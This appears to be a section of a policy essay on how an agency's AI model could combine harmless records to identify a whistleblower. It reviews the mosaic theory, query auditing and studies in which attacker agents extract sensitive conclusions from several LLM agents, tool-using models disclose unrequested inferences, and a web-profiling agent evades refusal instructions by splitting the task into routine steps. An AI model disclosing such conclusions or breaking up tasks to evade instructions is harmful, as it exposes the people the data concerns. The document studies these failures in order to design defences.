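Under US rules on classification by compilation, officials may classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal a secret relationship that none of them reveals alone. The hypothetical agency could similarly leave the roster, door log and leave record open separately but restrict any document that combines them. However, someone would have to notice the danger in advance, and the restriction would not stop a reader from obtaining the three records separately and combining them from memory.

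Classification by compilation rests on the mosaic theory, which the US government often relies on when it refuses to release records to the public. David Pozen, then a law student at Yale, criticised this use of the theory in a 2005 interview published by WNYC Studios. He accepted that harmless facts can become dangerous in combination, but objected that the argument applies to almost any fact and that nobody can disprove a claim about what unknown adversaries might piece together. An agency with a weak reason for secrecy will therefore find the argument attractive.

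Pozen's worst example was North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft, in which the government used the mosaic theory to close a whole category of deportation hearings without considering them individually. His counterexample was a reporter's request for summary statistics on search warrants that let the FBI delay telling the target. The government argued that the numbers would help adversaries adapt, but the court examined that specific claim, found it too weak and ordered the release. Jaffer (2010) makes a similar distinction in *The Mosaic Theory*, writing that the theory is uncontroversial as a fact about the world and that disputes begin when someone uses it as an argument.

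An agency that restricts which records its assistant can combine could easily repeat the government's mistake. A cautious official could justify closing almost any record because it might reveal something sensitive when combined with others. The official should have to name the conclusion that needs protecting and the records that lead to it, so a supervisor can check whether they do.

### Auditing the questions

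If the danger comes from a series of answers, the software could check each new question against all the earlier ones. This is called query auditing. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, distinguish offline auditing, which looks for disclosures after they have happened, from online auditing, which decides whether to answer each question as it arrives.

Online auditing is computationally hard even for very simple data. Suppose w, x, y and z each stand for one employee's answer to a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and a database has given out three totals:

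x + y + w = 1

y + z = 1

x + z = 1

The last two equations make x equal to y, and if both were 1 the first total would be at least 2. So x and y are 0, w and z are 1, and the questioner knows all four answers, even though the equations would have many solutions if the variables could be any numbers. To catch this, the auditor must determine whether any variable has the same value in every possible solution. For 40 employees there are 2⁴⁰ combinations of answers, or about a trillion. Good software can skip most of them, but the problem is coNP-complete, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a huge family of problems that computer scientists believe have none. For totals of ordinary numbers, *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure* describes the time and memory that auditing needs in the general case as excessive.

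An assistant answers in paragraphs, which are much harder to audit than equations. The auditor would have to work out everything the analyst could infer by combining those paragraphs with what they already know.

Refusals can also reveal restricted information. In an example that Shmatikov credits to Kobbi Nissim, a questioner learns that three numbers add up to 15 and then asks for the largest. The auditor refuses, which it would do only if the answer revealed one of the numbers. That happens only if the largest is 5, so all three must be 5. In the fraud matter, an analyst could ask about the 40 employees one at a time and identify the whistleblower as the only one the assistant refuses to discuss.

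*Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) proposes a solution in which the auditor bases each refusal only on what the questioner already knows, namely the questions so far and the earlier answers. The questioner could have predicted the refusal, so it reveals nothing new. The assistant would therefore have to refuse to combine door logs with leave records for any employee on any date, even though many of those refusals would protect nobody.

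### When several agents each hold a piece

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests whether language models notice that their answers will combine to reveal something sensitive. In each of its 119 scenarios, several agents each hold one harmless table. One table might match customer numbers to names, another might match them to purchases, and a third might list insurance claims. An attacker who questions all three agents can discover that a customer with no diagnosed heart condition is monitoring himself for one. The paper also includes harmless conclusions that require the same kind of combination, to test whether a defence blocks useful work.

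The attacker was always Qwen3-32B, and it received a correct plan of what to ask. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of sensitive conclusions the attacker failed to reach, then the share of harmless conclusions it reached, and a good defence scores high on both.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31% / 69% | 34% / 66% | 71% / 64% |
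| With a list of forbidden combinations | 36% / 76% | 34% / 67% | 76% / 64% |
| With the list and the agent's past questions | 30% / 64% | 39% / 74% | 92% / 64% |
| Agent also estimates what the questioner knows | 89% / 57% | 97% / 53% | 94% / 62% |
| Agent votes several times, and any objection blocks | 97% / 57% | 93% / 61% | 81% / 66% |
| Agents share their histories, and any objection blocks | 87% / 70% | 90% / 70% | 88% / 66% |

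The first row overstates how well the defenders did. With Qwen3-32B defending, the attacker failed to reach 31% of the sensitive conclusions and 31% of the harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows the same pattern. These defenders weren't distinguishing sensitive conclusions from harmless ones, and many of their apparent successes were probably attacks that failed for reasons unrelated to the defense.

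The list of forbidden combinations barely helped the two weaker defenders, even when they also had their past questions, but GPT-5 used the same information well. Sharing histories gave the best balance for Gemini, which makes sense because an agent otherwise can't see the questions its colleagues answered. An agency with a single gate already has this shared history.

### When one agent holds every piece

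Patil and colleagues studied an attacker, but the analyst in the fraud matter is not one, and neither are the users in *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In one of the paper's illustrations, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The assistant finds a restaurant bill, a calendar entry for a lunch, a contact card showing that the guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about non-compete agreements. It then sends the user's manager a report suggesting that the user is looking for another job.

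The researchers built 1,000 synthetic cases of this kind. Each gives the model six tools, two to five of which return information the task requires. Each of those results also contains a fragment of a sensitive conclusion that the task does not require. The model picks its tools, reads the results and writes an answer.

Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of them. GPT-5.4 disclosed it least often, at 86.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro most often, at 90.6%. Spreading the fragments over more tools gave no protection, as disclosure rose from 78.7% when inferring the conclusion took two tool returns to 93.4% when it took five.

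Defences helped only a little:

- Turning on extended reasoning in four of the models reduced disclosure from 89.4% to 81.4%. In 11% of cases, the conclusion appeared in the model's visible reasoning but not in its answer, so an agency that checks only answers would miss it.
- Instructions to reveal only what the task required reduced disclosure to 69.8% with reasoning on, and the models completed slightly fewer tasks.
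- Training Qwen3-32B on examples of safe and unsafe answers reduced its disclosure from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate set of 500 cases.

These rates show that models rarely hold back a conclusion when nobody has told them which one to protect. But Qiao and colleagues designed every case to contain a sensitive conclusion, so the rates don't measure how often models reveal one in ordinary work. Withholding records wouldn't have solved the problem, because the task needed every record that held a fragment.

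### When the pieces are public

Some assistants can also search the web, which adds records that no agency label covers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues built an agent called IcebergExplorer that starts with a person's name and affiliation and searches public sources, using each new fact to write the next query. They tested it on 30 consenting authors of computer science papers.

| Searcher | Facts found per person | Facts that were correct | Time per person |
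|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| IcebergExplorer with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes |

A profile by Gemini cost less than $3. Academics leave unusually full public records, so the researchers repeated the test with 30 volunteers from other backgrounds, who checked the results themselves. Using GPT-4.1, the agent found an average of 68 facts about each volunteer in about six minutes, and 92% were right. From one volunteer's posts about cafés and restaurants, it worked out a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth, none of which appeared in any single post.

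Most of the facts were less intimate, such as jobs and awards. At 93% accuracy, a profile with 96 facts contains about seven false ones, and an investigator can't tell which they are without checking.

Chen and colleagues also tried instructing the models to refuse privacy-invading tasks. The instruction had no effect in 15 of the 16 combinations of four models and four stages of the process, and in the other it stopped 6.9% of attempts. The agent had divided the profiling into routine steps, such as scoring a search result or extracting facts from a page, none of which looked like an invasion of privacy. Hiding instructions in people's web pages to confuse the agent worked at most 0.23% of the time.

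In the fraud matter, removing the leave record from the file might therefore not be enough. If one of the three remaining employees posted a photograph from that other city on March 13, an assistant with web access could finish the calculation without that record.

### What newer models change

GPT-5.4 is the newest OpenAI model in these experiments, and the profiling study used much older models. Stronger models will probably follow explicit restrictions better, as GPT-5 did when it had the list and the past questions. They will also need fewer clues to reach a conclusion and can consider more records at once.

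These two improvements don't cancel out, because a restriction helps only with the conclusions that somebody thought to list, whereas better inference applies to everything in the file. The small difference between GPT-5.4 and the weaker models in Qiao and colleagues' tests suggests that capability alone isn't enough for a model to recognize which conclusions to withhold.

### Four defences in the fraud matter

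**Forbidden combinations.** The agency could write a rule that no session may use the roster, the door log and the leave record together. Software should enforce it, since the weaker models in Patil and colleagues' tests mostly ignored lists of forbidden combinations. The monitor that Palumbo and colleagues built for rules between matters could also enforce this one. The rule would stop the calculation at three employees, or sooner if it also covered pairs of records.

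It is hard to know which combinations of records to forbid. An agency with 200 types of record has 19,900 possible pairs and more than 1.3 million possible sets of three. Records can also substitute for one another, so an analyst who can't use the door log may get the same result from parking receipts. An analyst can get around a rule that applies only within a session by opening a second one, and two colleagues can get around a rule that applies to each person by comparing notes. It is therefore best to forbid combinations only for a few secrets that the agency knows it has, and to apply the rule to all dates so that it doesn't single out March 12.

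**A running total of exposure.** Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, gives a conversation a score that rises as personal details accumulate:

exposure = Σ w × (1 + 0.3 × d)

The sum covers each type of detail seen so far. The weight w is higher for more revealing types, for example 0.30 for an organisation, 0.50 for a location, 0.60 for a person's name and 0.85 for a medical condition. d is the number of other types already present, so each new type also raises the scores of the earlier ones. When the sum reaches a threshold such as 2.0, CAMP replaces the real details throughout the conversation with invented ones before sending it to the model.

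An ordinary invoice containing a name, a firm and an address scores (0.60 + 0.30 + 0.50) × 1.6 = 2.24, so the first document the analyst opens would cross the threshold. The roster, which contains names and the firm, scores only 1.17. The leave record adds nothing unless it mentions an illness. The score counts types of detail, but what matters here is how many people still match the details.

CAMP also has a different purpose, which is to protect users from an outside company that runs the model. It restores the real names before showing the answer. In four synthetic conversations, it kept all the real details from the model, whereas a tool that checked each message separately let through three to six types of detail. This protection would be useful to an agency that rents its model. But the model could still infer that an employee with an invented name is the only one left, and CAMP would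 then show the analyst that employee's real name.

A more suitable total would be the number of employees who still match, and the assistant would stop when fewer than five remain. But applying this limit to every question would block "Who approved the price increases?", because the correct answer is also one person.

**Review before delivery.** Tallam argues that a system should enforce limits on combinations before it returns the result. A reviewer, whether a person or a second model, can then see the conclusion. But only a reviewer who knows about the complaint can recognise that an employee who may have printed a price list is the whistleblower. Even then, if the system withholds only that answer, the refusal confirms the whistleblower's identity.

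The agency could instead send a supervisor every question about who supplied a document, whether or not the matter has a confidential source. The refusal would then depend only on the question. This rule would catch "Who could have printed this?" but not a request to list everyone who worked late, entered the accounts office and took the next day off, because that request doesn't mention a document. The assistant could also stop at the three remaining names and leave the analyst to open the leave record. A reviewer checking each answer on its own would find nothing wrong in either case.

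A cap of ten people per session would prevent the assistant from comparing all 40 employees, provided the software counts the people in the records. The roster alone contains 12 names, which exceeds the cap. The cap would not stop an analyst who already suspects someone from using the three records to confirm the suspicion.

### The investigator's job

Investigators may object that these restrictions would prevent them from doing their work. A detective finds out who forged an invoice by comparing a roster with a door log, and Hesse's police wanted their software because keeping files separate had hidden connections between murders. Investigators may say that an assistant that can't combine three records is no more useful to the agency than paper.

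The objection is right that nothing is wrong with the calculation itself, and a general ban on it would do more harm than good. But the authority to investigate is limited to a particular subject and scope. Matter 26-0117 authorises the agency to find out who inflated the firm's prices, not to identify the person who reported them.

US courts have considered a related argument about surveillance. In *Maynard*, an appeals court found that police actions that are not searches individually may together amount to a search, according to *New Law Review Article*. When the case reached the Supreme Court, Justices Alito and Sotomayor supported some version of this approach, Just Security reports. These opinions concern how police gather information, not how they search files they already hold, so they support the reply only by analogy. The German judgment on police data analysis is a closer parallel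 because it required a separate justification for linking lawful records.

Under the mosaic theory, records that are harmless individually can reveal sensitive information when combined. Pallitto (2012), in *The Mosaic Theory in Individual Rights Litigation*, points out that the US government uses this theory both to withhold information from the public and to gather more for itself. An agency that withholds harmless records because an outsider might combine them should accept that its own staff can combine them too.

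Scope is not always clear. The analyst had a proper reason to ask about the price list, since the agency may have to prove the list is genuine. Comparing it with the copy on the firm's server would probably do that without naming anyone. But the whistleblower's identity may become evidence in the fraud matter if the firm claims the list is a forgery, or if the whistleblower turns out to have helped set the prices.

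The records and the arithmetic are the same in all these situations, so software can't tell them apart. A supervisor cleared for both matters has to decide whether the fraud team needs the name. Meanwhile, the agency can leave staff records out of sessions opened to examine documents, and the assistant then couldn't use the file to narrow down the 40 possible senders.
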